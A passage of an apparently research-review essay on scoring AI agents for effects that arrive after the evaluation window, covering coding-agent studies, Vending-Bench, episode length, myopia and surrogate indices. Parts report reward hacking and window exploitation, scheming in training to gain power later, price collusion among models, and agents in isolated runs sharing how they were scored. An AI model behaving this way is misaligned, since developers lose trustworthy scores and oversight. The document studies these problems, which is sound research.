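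*r*<sub>1</sub> + *g* *r*<sub>2</sub> + … + *g*<sup>*T*−1</sup> *r*<sub>T</sub> + *g*<sup>*T*</sup> *v*(*s*<sub>T</sub>).

In one of their experiments, an agent moved around a small grid with a prize of 50 in one corner and 20 in another. Each move cost 1, and each run lasted at most three steps. When the training method treated the time limit as the end of the task, the agent learned to head for the nearest prize. With the repair, it learned to head for the 50 from every square, including those more than three steps away. The value estimates linked the short runs together, because the squares beside the prize gained a high estimated value first, and then the squares beside those did too. With the same repair, a simulated one-legged robot trained in runs of 200 steps learned to hop for at least a million.

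The same correction works for the shortcut. Suppose scoring stops after month two with a discount factor of 0.9, when the shortcut's score is 8.29. The remaining 22 months of costs are worth −8.11 at that point, or −6.57 when discounted by two more months. Adding them brings the total to 1.72, the same score the developer would get by waiting two years. Even a crude estimate would be enough here, because careful work still scores higher as long as the estimate captures at least a fifth of the remaining cost.

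Pardo and colleagues note that the method needs reliable predictions, and they recommend starting runs from varied positions so that the agent sees enough of the task. But if every run in a coding agent's training starts with a bug report and ends at submission, no run extends to month three. A value estimate learned only from those runs can't predict problems that appear after submission, so the developer would have to get that information from somewhere else.

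### Patches that pass the tests

Many coding benchmarks score work only at submission. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source projects, counts a patch as correct if it passes a set of tests. METR's *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) compares this with a stricter standard, whether a project's maintainers would merge the patch, or accept it into the project's code. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to that code.) Four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches, most of which had passed the tests, without being told whether a person or a model had written them.

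The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had accepted years before, and approved only 68% of them. METR therefore treated 68% approval, rather than 100%, as a full score. The models' average score was still 24 percentage points lower based on the maintainers' reviews than based on the tests, and about half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been good enough to merge.

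Some patches were rejected because they didn't solve the problem or broke other code, which better tests could have caught immediately. The rejections for code quality, such as wordy code or code that ignored the project's conventions, are closer to the shortcut example, where the harm appears later. But a maintainer who rejects messy code is predicting trouble, much as an investor does when she sells a stock, and nobody waited to see whether the trouble arrived.

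The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a review, so METR doesn't claim that the agents were incapable of writing acceptable patches. The gap between test results and maintainers' judgments may also have narrowed since the study, because its newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and most of that model's improvement over Claude Opus 4 was in code quality. METR found weak evidence that the gap was widening, but that evidence mostly disappeared when the comparison included only models that had been the best available at their release.

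### Agents that inherit their own code

Researchers can directly observe the problems an agent's decisions cause later if they make it build on its own earlier work. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) contains 36 programming problems split into 196 stages. At each stage the agent receives a new requirement and must extend its earlier code. One problem starts with a tool that searches Python files. The tool must then handle JavaScript and C++, and eventually Go, Rust and Java. An agent that builds assumptions about Python into every part of the program has a lot to rewrite at the second stage.

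None of the 15 models tested completed a whole problem. The best, GPT-5.5, passed every test at 14.8% of the stages. This measure is strict because each stage repeats all the earlier tests, so one early mistake can make every later stage fail. Counting only the tests for new requirements, GPT-5.5 passed 28.1%.

Orlanski and colleagues also tracked what they call erosion, the tendency of a program's logic to pile up in a few tangled functions. They give each function a weight of

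complexity × √(lines of code),

where complexity is the number of independent paths through the function. Erosion is the share of the total weight in functions with a complexity above 10. If a program has one function of 100 lines with a complexity of 20, and ten functions of 25 lines with a complexity of 4, the large one weighs 200 and the small ones 20 each. Its erosion is 50%.

Erosion rose in 77% of the agents' runs, compared with 53% of 473 human-run Python projects, and its average level was twice as high in the agents' code. The comparison isn't entirely fair to the agents, because each of their stages adds a major feature to a young program, while a human change may be a small correction to a mature one. Erosion also measures how untidy the code is rather than how much harm the untidiness does, and Patel and colleagues found that standard complexity measures are a poor guide to that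 harm.

Pan and colleagues' chains of tasks measure the harm directly, but their gap of 5.6 percentage points counts only success on the new task. If earlier tests must also pass, agents succeed 33.6% of the time when they start from the developers' code and 19.6% when they start from their own, a gap of 14 points. The gap on the new task alone grew from 4.0 points at the second task in the chain to 7.2 at the third. When the starting code already failed earlier tests, agents got every test to pass in only 1.9% of attempts.

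Scoring each task separately would have missed most of the damage. But the earlier tests were already failing when the agent submitted its earlier work, so a score based on the right tests would have caught the problem then. In these chains, the usual score's narrow coverage is a bigger problem than its timing.

### A score that favours later results

Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-CI*, turn discounting around. They took 100 stretches of real project history, averaging 233 days each, and gave agents up to 20 rounds to bring the old code up to the standard of the new. If *a*<sub>i</sub> is the agent's progress after round *i*, measured by the tests its code passes, its score after *N* rounds is

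(γ*a*<sub>1</sub> + γ²*a*<sub>2</sub> + … + γ<sup>*N*</sup>*a*<sub>N</sub>) / (γ + γ² + … + γ<sup>*N*</sup>).

This has the form of a discounted return, except that γ is normally at least 1, so later rounds count at least as much as earlier ones. Suppose one agent's progress over three rounds is 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, and another's is 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. The first agent scores higher when γ is 1 (0.50 to 0.47), but the second scores higher when γ is 2 (0.57 to 0.46).

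Real rankings also changed as γ increased. Models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and MiniMax fell, while Kimi, GLM and Qwen models rose. Models from the same company tended to move together, which Chen and colleagues suspect is due to differences in training. They didn't test this, and a model can rise simply because it starts slowly. Regressions are a more direct sign of trouble. Most models broke something that had worked before in more than three quarters of the tasks, and only two, both Claude Opus models, avoided doing so in more than half.

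### Real projects after the agents arrive

The closest match to the shortcut example comes from real software teams. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compared 806 open-source projects that adopted Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, with 1,380 similar projects that did not. In the first month, the adopters added three to five times as much code as they otherwise would have, but this gain disappeared after two months. The complexity of their code rose by 41%, warnings from software that scans for likely faults rose by 30%, and both stayed high. The study also linked the extra complexity and warnings to slower work later. A team that judged Cursor after one month would have seen the increase in output, but not that it was temporary or that work later slowed.

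Agarwal, He and Vasilescu (2026), in *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?*, applied a similar method to agents that submit whole changes on their own. Where the agent was the project's first AI tool, the number of code changes rose by 36% and complexity by 35%. Where developers already used AI editors, output barely changed but complexity still rose by 43%, so a larger volume of code can't fully explain the added complexity. However, Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that complexity in this second group was already higher than expected two months before developers adopted the agents, so something else may have contributed.

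How a team works may matter as much as the agent. *A Few Pages of Markdown* (2026) reports that, among projects whose first AI tool was an agent, complexity rose by 53% where developers had stored no instructions for AI tools with their code, and by 27% where they had. Teams that write such instructions are probably more careful in other ways, so the instructions may not have caused the difference.

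### Twice the output and no more reversals

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software firm. In June 2025, the firm's technology chief had told them to use AI to double their output, measured as the number of changes merged per engineer. Developers proposed an average of 21.2 changes a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, when AI was writing about 90% of them.

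The share of changes that reversed earlier ones fell slightly, whereas it should have risen if the extra code had been poor. In the 7 or 14 days after an AI-written change, its author was also no more likely to submit a bug fix for the same project than a new feature.

This is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but the evaluation window is short, as it is in the example, where the shortcut still looks like the better choice two weeks after the job. Much of the code was less than six months old when the data ended in April 2026, because the AI-written share of changes rose fastest after November 2025. He and his colleagues describe their quality measures as short-horizon proxies that miss maintainability, and say they cannot rule out quality costs. The share of changes that any human reviewed also fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that drew a written human comment fell from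 39% to 21%.

The company's results don't necessarily contradict the open-source studies. Code can become more tangled for a long time before anyone has to undo a change. The company also had newer models for much of the period, and professional staff who could correct small problems along the way. He and colleagues cite a controlled experiment in which developers who later extended code written with AI help found it no harder to work with. That is more direct evidence about maintenance than a complexity score, and it supports a milder view of the problem. Early measures of agents' work do leave out later maintenance problems, but nobody has yet shown how large those problems are with current models and competent review.

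### A year in the vending business

A simulation can show an agent the consequences of its actions over a year without anyone waiting a year. In Vending-Bench 2, built by the testing company Andon Labs, an agent runs a vending machine business for a simulated year, ordering stock, setting prices and negotiating with suppliers, some of whom try to cheat it. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the headline score is an average over five such runs. A chart from an Andon Labs conference talk, published by AI Engineer (2026), shows a run taking about 2,000 turns, compared with about 75 for typical coding benchmarks.

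In the original version of the test, the agents mainly struggled to keep track of what was going on. Andon Labs reported, according to The Decoder, that every model had runs in which it misread delivery schedules, forgot orders or fell into "meltdown" loops from which it rarely recovered. This happened regardless of how much text the model could take in at once. In the second version, GPT-5.1 paid dishonest suppliers before receiving the goods and paid far too much for cans of soda, according to the blog post *Evaluating Long Horizon Agent Performance* (2026). The post also gives Andon Labs' estimate that a good strategy could make about $63,000 in the year.

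Newer models still seem to fall well short of that. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a version in which three models ran competing machines and could email each other. Claude Opus 5 had the highest average final balance, $11,182. This is less than a fifth of the score possible without competition. Competition reduces profits, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but the gap is large.

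The models in that contest also began to coordinate their prices. GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price and soon sold below it. This might look like short-termism, since breaking a price deal brings in customers immediately but may start a price war later. It might equally have been a sound decision, and real customers would have been better off without the deal.

Because the score covers a whole year, it includes April losses caused by bad orders in March. But it excludes anything that happens after December, so an agent with information that the simulation is about to end has good reason to stop restocking and maintaining good relations with its suppliers. In a real business, a new owner taking over on January 1 would then start with an empty machine.

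### Exploiting the window or lacking the skill

An agent that exploits its evaluation window gives up later value to raise its score before the cut-off, and would behave differently if the developer moved the cut-off. An agent that lacks skill at long tasks would do just as badly if every consequence counted. A longer window therefore removes the first agent's reason to sacrifice later value, but doesn't by itself improve the second agent's skill.

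The clearest cases of exploitation come from the small simulations of Pardo and colleagues. In one, an agent can jump into a trap that gives a reward of 1 immediately and −1 at every later step. An agent that can see how much time is left can learn to wait until the last step and then jump. In another, a one-legged robot could also see how much time was left in its 300-step run. It learned to hop normally until the end and then throw itself forwards to gain extra distance, though it would have fallen over if the run had continued. These agents needed to see the time left because their best action changed as it ran out. A coding agent can exploit early scoring without that information, because scoring always stops when it submits.

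Most of the failures in the language-model studies were failures of skill rather than examples of this problem, because they lowered the agent's own score. An agent that pays a supplier who never delivers gains nothing from it within the simulated year. Most of the broken code in the chains of Pan and colleagues didn't benefit the agent either. In 28% of the cases where an agent inherited failing tests from its own earlier work, it had produced no valid change at all on the previous task.

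Code that passes its tests but is needlessly messy is harder to classify. When Orlanski and colleagues told agents to avoid wordy and over-engineered code, GPT-5.5's average erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21, so it was already able to write cleaner code than it did without the instruction. However, for two of the three models tested this way, the code still got worse from the first stage to the last. The agents could write tidier code when told to, but they mostly couldn't keep it tidy as the program grew, which looks like a limit of skill.

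GPT-5.5 also passed all the tests at fewer stages with the instruction (9.2%) than without it (14.8%). The difference is only 11 stages out of 196, and another model, GPT-5.3 Codex, passed just as many with the instruction as without. But if tidy code does make an agent less likely to pass, training on test results alone will push agents towards messy code.

A tidy patch and a messy one earn the same reward, so an agent's style may depend on whatever else shaped it. Much of the mess may come from this rather than from exploitation or inability. METR's review fits this explanation, since GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed the tests on nearly the same number of problems, 61 and 63 out of 95, but the maintainers found GPT-5's code quality substantially worse.

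A fairly inexpensive experiment could help separate these explanations. Researchers could give the same agent the same task twice, scoring it only on the current tests both times. They would tell it in the first run that it will have to extend the code itself next week, and in the second that nobody will ever touch the code again. If the agent took more care in the first run, it would have the skill to plan for later work and would be using it selectively. If the code were equally messy both times, poor skill or habit would be the more likely cause. None of these studies of coding agents made that comparison.

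## Does training on short episodes produce AI systems with short-term goals?

Suppose two coding agents pass the same tests and earn the same reward. One is trying to pass tests, while the other is trying to keep the project healthy for ten years and passes the tests because broken patches would harm the project. Training treats them alike, so we can't determine a trained agent's goals just from what a short scoring period rewards.

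An agent's goal here is an outcome it steers towards even in situations that never came up in training. This can differ from what the developer rewarded. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) cites the example of an agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right end of the level, and the agent learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin.

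An agent can earn a lot of reward in training without wanting reward itself. *Reward is not the optimization target* uses the term "reward optimizer" only for an agent that would reliably choose reward without finishing the task over finishing the task without reward.

### Two meanings of "episode"

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes two meanings of "episode" in *Scheming AIs* (2023), a report on whether AI systems might fake good behaviour in training to gain power later. The *intuitive episode* is whatever unit seems natural to a person, such as a game of chess, a conversation with a user, or one bug-fixing run. The *incentivized episode* is the period after an action over which training directly penalises the system for ignoring the action's consequences. If training runs from January 1 to July 1, the incentivized episode can't be longer than six months, because nothing that happens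 after July 1 can affect the network, but it may be only minutes long. A *beyond-episode goal* is a goal about what happens after the incentivized episode ends.

Developers can choose the intuitive episode, but they have to work out the incentivized one from the details of the training method. For example, language models first learn by predicting the next word or part of a word. The incentivized episode is longer than a single prediction, even if one calls each prediction an episode. In the standard network design, the model's computation at one word also helps it predict later words, and training rewards that too.

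Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* defines an episode as the set of actions that share a reward. If a model does a job and then earns a separate reward for checking its own work, the job and the check are different episodes, even within one transcript. Several transcripts can also make up one episode if a single reward depends on all of them.

For the bug-fixing agent, the two meanings match if the training program restores the original code before every run. If each run instead starts from the code the previous run left, a messy patch on Monday could lower the reward on Tuesday. Whether training would then push the agent to write tidier code on Monday depends on the training method.

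### An experiment from 2020

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied this problem in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, using a game in which an agent plays against its past self. In each round the agent cooperates or defects, and its reward depends on both that choice and its choice in the previous round.

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last round | −0.5 | −1 |
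| Cooperated last round | +0.5 | 0 |

An agent that defects gains half a point in that round and loses a full point in the next. Always defecting therefore averages −0.5 points a round, compared with 0 for always cooperating.

The researchers set the discount factor to 0, so that only the current round counted, and hoped to see the agent defect. The agent consisted of a single adjustable number that set how often it defected. If it cooperates with probability *p*, defecting earns it *p* − 0.5 on average and cooperating earns *p* − 1, so defecting is better by half a point whatever *p* is. A basic policy-gradient method, which strengthens each action according to the reward credited to it, learned to defect.

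Then they added population-based training, which trains many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. This compares whole learners instead of single actions. A learner that cooperates with probability *p* averages (*p* − 1)/2 per round, so cooperating more raises its average. The learners often ended up cooperating when populations were large and replacement was frequent, even though the rewards and the discount factor had not changed.

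Q-learning, which keeps a running average of what each action has earned, sometimes led to cooperation even without a population. If an agent usually repeats its last action, most of its cooperation follows cooperation and earns 0, while most of its defection follows defection and earns −0.5. Cooperation can therefore look as good as defection. In 10 of 30 runs the agent cooperated most of the time, but only when the researchers started it with a made-up record of a bad result from defecting and set its previous action to cooperation. Otherwise it always learned to defect.

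As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues moved the learners between copies of the game, so that the benefit of one learner's cooperation went to whichever learner came next. Cooperation fell almost to the level without population-based training, though in some small populations it still reached 20%. They also tested the remedy in a simulated news service, where a program learned to predict what users would click. Population-based training made that program accurate sooner, but it also changed the users' interests more and drove some types of user away faster. The remedy did little to reduce either effect.

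These learners were tiny, so the experiment is better evidence that the training method matters than that today's language models plan across episodes. As Carlsmith understands it, ordinary policy-gradient training can keep episodes separate, perhaps by default, and an extra layer of selection may exert much weaker pressure than direct adjustments to the network. A developer could still add such a layer without noticing, for example by training five versions of an agent and keeping the one whose customers are happiest after six months. Runs may also not stay separate. In August 2026, METR reported that agents in supposedly isolated runs had exchanged information about how their work was scored.

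### Why a goal might reach further than the episode

Even if the incentivized episode really is ten minutes long, the agent's goal may extend beyond it. Carlsmith imagines an agent that is rewarded for the gold coins it collects in ten minutes. It might learn to want coins within the ten minutes, or coins over all time. If grabbing coins quickly is the best plan in either case, both goals earn the same reward. He compares this to evolution. It has had only a few billion years to work, so it can't have selected people for effects a trillion years away, but some people still care about the very distant future.

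The long-term goal might even earn more reward, because "collect coins" may be simpler than "collect coins until the ten minutes are up", which could leave more of the network free for finding coins. This is speculative, and it is hard to say what counts as simple inside a neural network. Comparing deadlines, Carlsmith finds it unclear that "five minutes" is meaningfully simpler than "a month".

The main reply is that a long-term goal sometimes reduces the reward an agent gets. Suppose the agent could spend eight of its ten minutes building a machine that will produce 1,000 coins a day from then on. An agent that wants coins for all time builds it, and collects 20 coins in the remaining two minutes instead of the 100 it could have collected in ten. Training then weakens whatever led it to build the machine. If choices like this come up often, the long-term goal should weaken.

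A long-term goal can survive training on short episodes if it rarely conflicts with getting a high score. It can also survive if the agent understands that it is in training and scores well so that the developer won't change its goal. Carlsmith uses the term "schemer" for an AI system that does this to gain power later. Redwood Research gives a reason to doubt that training would produce a schemer, which has to reason that a high score now will serve its long-term goal. In training, this extra step always leads to the same action as simply wanting a high score, so it is wasted effort and might disappear. The argument is weaker when developers deliberately train a long-term goal, because the agent then regularly uses its long-term reasoning.

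Developers have good reasons to use short episodes to train AI systems with long-term goals. A company may want an agent that maximises next year's profit, but it can't run thousands of year-long episodes. Carlsmith suggests that it could instead reward actions that its staff expect to raise next year's profit. If this works, the agent's goal extends far beyond the episode, as the company intended, but the agent may instead just learn to impress the staff. Ordinary safety training already has a similar long-term aim. A conversation lasts minutes, but Carlsmith points out that developers want a chatbot to refuse to help build a bomb even if nobody will set it off for a decade.

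Forecasts also provide less information than results. Staff may be able to see that a plan will probably make the company successful in three years but not whether it will hurt other people along the way. A reward based on what actually happened over the three years could depend on both. Rewarding forecasts carries more risk that the agent ends up with a long-term goal that nobody wanted.

Lengthening the episode has a similar side effect. Training on month-long episodes still puts no direct pressure on the agent to care about what happens after the month ends. But it gives the agent practice at predicting and weighing distant consequences, which the agent could later use to pursue a long-term goal. Carlsmith thinks this makes goals that extend beyond the episode somewhat more likely, though he describes part of his reasoning as a hazy intuition.

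### Short goals with long plans

A system can be useful on a long project without having a long-term goal. Carlsmith imagines someone who wants to make a billion dollars by the end of next year, legally and ethically, and asks an AI system for each next step. The system cares only about whether the person approves of its latest suggestion. If the person can recognise a good step but couldn't have thought of it, the system's best way to win approval is to suggest steps that lead to the billion. It therefore helps with a year-long plan even though its own goal extends only a few minutes ahead. So an agent's success on week-long jobs is weak evidence that it cares about anything beyond the next reward.

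An AI system's goals can also cover less time than the episode. Redwood Research describes an agent that cares only about the reward credited to its current action. With a single reward at the end of a run, this agent would behave just like one that cared about the whole run. The two would behave differently if the developer scored each step separately, as in a method called MONA.

The meaning of a short-term goal is less clear after training. A system that wants a high score on its current episode might treat each user request as an episode, or it might treat its entire deployment as one. In the second case, its goal would be long-term in practice. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* adds that a more ambitious goal could appear after training. It might arise by chance, from an unusually ambitious task, or from the system reflecting on what else to pursue when seeking reward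 no longer makes sense because nobody is giving any.

### Making agents short-sighted on purpose

Some AI safety researchers have hoped that short-sightedness could keep AI systems from faking good behaviour in training. Faking means giving something up now for a later benefit, so an agent that never makes such trades would have no reason to do it. The essay *Open Problems with Myopia* explores this idea and distinguishes myopic training, which ignores later rewards, from myopic cognition, in which the agent itself gives them no weight. Myopic training might produce myopic cognition but doesn't guarantee it.

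In the essay's test case, pressing a button earns the agent 1 point in the current episode but takes away 10 in the next. A far-sighted agent doesn't press it, while a short-sighted one should press it every time, even though it then averages about −9 points per episode. The researchers want an agent that reliably presses the button, because an agent that holds back is giving up reward now for more later, as a deceptive system does.

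A clever agent might hold back even if it cares only about the present episode, because it could reason that its predecessor thinks exactly as it does. If it presses, its predecessor probably pressed too, and it has already lost 10 points. If it holds back, its predecessor probably held back too. Holding back therefore looks better by 9 points within this episode alone. Something similar happened in Krueger's Q-learning runs without any reasoning, because agents that cooperated in one round had usually cooperated in the round before.

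Uncertainty can have the same effect. In another version, pressing the button takes 10 points from every agent after step 1,000. An agent that doesn't know which step it is on should not press the button if it thinks there is more than a 10% chance that it is past step 1,000, because it then expects to lose more than the 1 point it gains. Deception might likewise benefit a system that can't tell training from real use, even if it cares only about the present.

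We can also infer little about what an agent wants from its short-sightedness. It could have the short-term goal of never pressing the button, and any sequence of actions is consistent with some short-term goal. The essay describes such cases as unlikely in practice.

It suggests building agents that ignore these arguments. They would never bargain with copies of themselves, and would always assume that they know where and when they are. One reader replied that this would probably be about as hard as giving the agents good goals. A later commenter is more hopeful about current methods, and thinks they should teach reward-seeking agents to defect in such games if developers include the games in training. But the commenter also expects that long-term values may win out once a system reasons for long enough.

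### How patient are language models?

Researchers have measured language models' time preferences mainly by asking them to choose between money now and more money later. In *EconEvals* (2025), 16 models had to choose for a user between $100 immediately and a larger sum one month to five years later. The models' choices implied annual interest rates from 3.8% for GPT-5 mini to 11.4% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. At 3.8%, a model prefers $104 in a year to $100 today.

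Most of the models were consistent, and in a follow-up test with six of them, changing the user's name made almost no difference. Reasoning models, which developers train heavily on tasks with checkable answers, were at both ends of the range, with o4-mini at 3.9% and Gemini 3 Pro Preview at 11.3%. This doesn't suggest that such training makes models impatient, though the models differ in many other ways. The rates are also close to what people earn on savings or pay on loans, so the models may just have been giving sensible financial advice.

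Smaller models give less orderly answers. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found that most of the models it tested, including several reasoning models, did not trade off delay against payment in any consistent way. Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, used a questionnaire that psychologists give to people. It assumes that a payment after *t* days is worth

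1/(1 + *kt*)

of its face value. For people, *k* was about 0.013, which makes $100 in 100 days worth $43 today. For the models, it was below 0.005, which makes the same payment worth at least $67. But when the models reasoned step by step before answering, the smaller one became less patient and the larger one more so.

Rios-Sialer and colleagues also tested whether models account for a deadline. They offered $20,000 in six months or at least $100,000 in ten years. In the key cases the deadline was one to five years away, so only the smaller sum could arrive in time. Qwen3-4B, a small model, chose the larger sum about half the time, mostly because of the order in which the options appeared. Several leading models chose correctly in 95% to 100% of cases. The researchers also increased the small model's odds of giving a long-term answer by a factor of about 3.4 by adding a fixed pattern to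 its internal activity.

Prompts can shift these preferences as well. Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, found that DeepSeek-Reasoner and grok-3-mini chose later rewards when prompted to think about the future. Because these preferences change so easily, they look more like responses to instructions than fixed goals.

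*Utility Engineering* (2025) found that GPT-4o's choices fit the formula above better than one in which value falls by the same percentage every year, and that larger models generally fit it better too. It concludes that these models place considerable weight on the future. The curve's shape doesn't establish that, since a steep enough version can make a payment in ten years worth almost nothing. People's choices tend to follow the same curve, so the models may have learned it from human writing. The main analysis also left out models whose answers were inconsistent.

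None of these studies compared a model trained on short episodes with one trained on long episodes. Their questions were also about payments, often to somebody else, and the answers may have little to do with what an agent pursues in its own work.

### Poor planning can look like impatience

Watching agents at work has a different drawback, because behaviour that looks short-sighted may come from a lack of skill, as in the coding studies. In *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026), agents answered questions by following a chain of links through a database of facts. When they chose the link that looked best at each step, their accuracy fell quickly as the chains got longer. The researchers also set traps, links that looked good at first but led to a worse part of the database. Looking a few steps ahead helped the same model avoid the traps and recover from earlier mistakes.

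The model had the same goal with either method, so its short-sighted choices came from how it searched. Training on longer tasks could improve an agent's planning without changing its goals, and the improvement might look like a shift toward longer-term goals.

### Testing for goals beyond the episode

Højmark and colleagues come closer to measuring goals. They tested whether a model does what it believes its grader, the program or model that scores its work, rewards. They trained two copies of the same model on invented documents. In the first copy's documents, the grader likes a certain coding style and the model's developer dislikes it. In the second copy's documents, these preferences are reversed. They then compared how often each copy used the style. If the first copy uses it 80% of the time and the second 30%, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour.

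The researchers applied this test to several stages of a capabilities-focused training run for OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. The gap in the grader's favour tended to grow during training, while the gaps between other authorities, such as the user and the developer, stayed small. Late in the run, the model's honesty also depended much more than it had earlier on whether it believed the grader rewarded honesty. As a check, they tested a version of gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained to exploit flaws in its scoring. Its gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original.

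This looks like what one would expect if training on scored tasks made a system want a high score on its current task, which is a short-term goal. But a system might also please the grader to protect some later aim, for example by avoiding changes to its goals, and Højmark and colleagues say their definition does not separate these two motives.

Redwood Research's idea of an "honest test" might distinguish systems that care only about their present reward from systems with plans for later. The developer truthfully offers the system full control of its own training process in an isolated container. The first kind should set its reward to the maximum, even if the developer then refuses to release the system, while the second kind has a reason to decline. The test is weak because the system may not believe the offer, and may suspect that the developer will step in and train it to behave differently.

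Training on the invented documents can avoid this problem, because the model learns a belief instead of reading a claim that it might distrust in a prompt. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), the full paper on the experiment, notes that researchers could use the same approach to study other dispositions. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* suggests writing the belief into the model's own reasoning and letting it continue from there. This would need fewer resources, but it wouldn't work well if the model does its real reasoning without words.

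To check whether a coding agent has long-term goals, researchers could teach one copy that a certain shortcut causes serious faults a year later, and teach another copy that the shortcut is harmless. Both would learn that no grader would ever see such faults. If the first copy avoids the shortcut more often, even when that makes it less likely to pass the tests, it gives some weight to what happens after the episode. Repeating the experiment on two agents whose training differed only in episode length would show whether shorter episodes lead to shorter-term goals.

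## How can an AI agent be scored on effects that arrive later?

A developer can't easily see an agent's goals, but she can choose what its score includes. In the earlier example, a shortcut gained 10 points on the day of the job and then lost 1 point a month for two years, while careful work gained 7 points and lost none later. If she scores the work that day, careful work scores higher only if she deducts more than 3 points for the shortcut's later losses, which total 24. A rough estimate of those losses is therefore enough, as long as it isn't badly wrong about the particular shortcuts the agent finds.

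An evaluator could wait for the effects to arrive, predict them from early signs, simulate them, or have an overseer judge each step by how useful it is likely to be.

### Waiting for the results

The developer can wait to see a patch's later effects instead of predicting them. One way is to lengthen the episode so that the agent keeps working on the project. Another is to let the agent finish in forty minutes and assign the reward two years later.

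Waiting two years for each score would slow learning. The training program could adjust the agent 36 times a day with forty-minute runs, but only once every two years with the longer wait. The developer could run thousands of projects at the same time, but they would all use the same version of the agent, so their results wouldn't show how an improved version behaves.

Late effects are also hard to attribute to the right action. Suppose that unrelated events, such as other people's patches, typically move a project's score up or down by 10 points a month. Some of these swings cancel out, but over two years they still add up to about 49 points, more than twice the 21-point gap between careful work and the shortcut. By the usual statistical standards, the developer would need about 85 projects of each kind to detect the effect of that single choice. The bug-fixing agent took 60 steps, and one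 late score doesn't show which of them caused the harm.

By then, the developer will probably have replaced the model. If the time horizons METR measures kept doubling every 3.6 months, they would grow about a hundredfold in two years. The developer could still train the new model on the old records, but it might no longer make the mistakes they contain, and they would not include any new mistakes it makes.

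Online platforms have some of the best evidence on what is gained by waiting longer to measure results. They test a change by showing it to a random group of users and comparing them with everyone else. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 experts, most of them from 15 such platforms. A typical test lasts between three days and three months, although the companies care about results over quarters or years. Longer tests take up engineers' time and keep some users from getting improvements. They can also end up measuring a series of versions instead of the one the company started with, because algorithms keep learning and engineers keep updating them.

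Some early test results have reversed when the test ran longer. Facebook removed several quality filters from the ranking of some users' feeds. After a month these users were more active than others by most measures, but after two years they were less active. When YouTube lowered the ranking of "trashy" videos, watch time fell 0.5% in three weeks, but by the third month it was higher than in the comparison group.

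The experts at the workshop nevertheless think that reversals are rare, and that they look more common than they are because interesting cases are more likely to be published. Microsoft's researchers could not find an experiment in which a significant result later became significant in the opposite direction. The known reversals mostly involve content quality, pricing, and games that charge players too aggressively.

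This is only partly reassuring for AI agents. Engineers propose changes they expect to be improvements. Training on a short-term score favors anything that raises the score, so it may produce the exceptions like clickbait much more often than engineers do.

### Predicting from early signs

Doctors who can't wait to see whether a cancer drug prolongs life often measure whether it shrinks tumours. Tumour size is then a surrogate outcome, an early measurement used to predict a later result. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) shows how to combine several surrogates into one prediction.

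Their method uses two sets of data. In the first, an experiment, researchers know who received a treatment and what happened soon afterwards. In the second, they know people's early and late outcomes, but not who was treated. They use the second set to estimate

μ(*s*, *x*) = E[*Y* | *S* = *s*, *X* = *x*],

which is the average late outcome *Y* among people with early outcomes *s* and background *x*. This is the surrogate index. They then calculate the index for everyone in the experiment and compare the treated group's average with the untreated group's.

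A developer could do the same with patches. Suppose that in old projects, each duplicated block of code was associated with a later loss of 1.5 points, and each warning from a code checker with a loss of 0.5 points. If the shortcut adds four duplicates and six warnings, its predicted loss is 9 points. This is far below the true loss of 24, but subtracting it lowers the shortcut's score to 1, well below the score for careful work.

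The method rests on three assumptions:

- **Unconfoundedness.** Within the experiment, treatment is random, or as good as random once researchers allow for people's backgrounds.
- **Surrogacy.** The treatment's whole effect on the late outcome passes through the early ones. This fails if the shortcut also leaves a security hole that neither count picks up.
- **Comparability.** Early outcomes predict late ones in the same way in both sets of data. This fails if people wrote the old projects and an agent's duplicates cause different problems from theirs.

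Researchers can't test surrogacy with these two data sets alone, because neither contains both the treatment and the late outcome. Athey and colleagues also show that a failure of comparability does little harm when the treatment barely moves the surrogates. But training pushes an agent to move the surrogates as far as it can, so the same failure can do more harm there.

### Nine years of results from eighteen months of data

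Athey and colleagues tested the index on GAIN, a 1980s Californian programme that helped welfare recipients find work. In Riverside, a trial randomly assigned 4,405 people to the programme and 1,040 to a control group. Over the next nine years, the programme raised average employment by 6.4 percentage points.

The researchers withheld that result and tried to estimate it from early data on employment, earnings and welfare payments. They used data on 13,725 people in three other places to learn how early outcomes relate to late ones. The table compares their estimates with those from a simpler method, which assumes that the average effect so far will last. All figures are in percentage points, and the withheld result is 6.4.

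| Quarters of data | Average effect so far | Surrogate index |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |

The programme's effect was large at first and then faded, so the simple method greatly overestimates the long-term effect for years. The index estimates it closely after six quarters.

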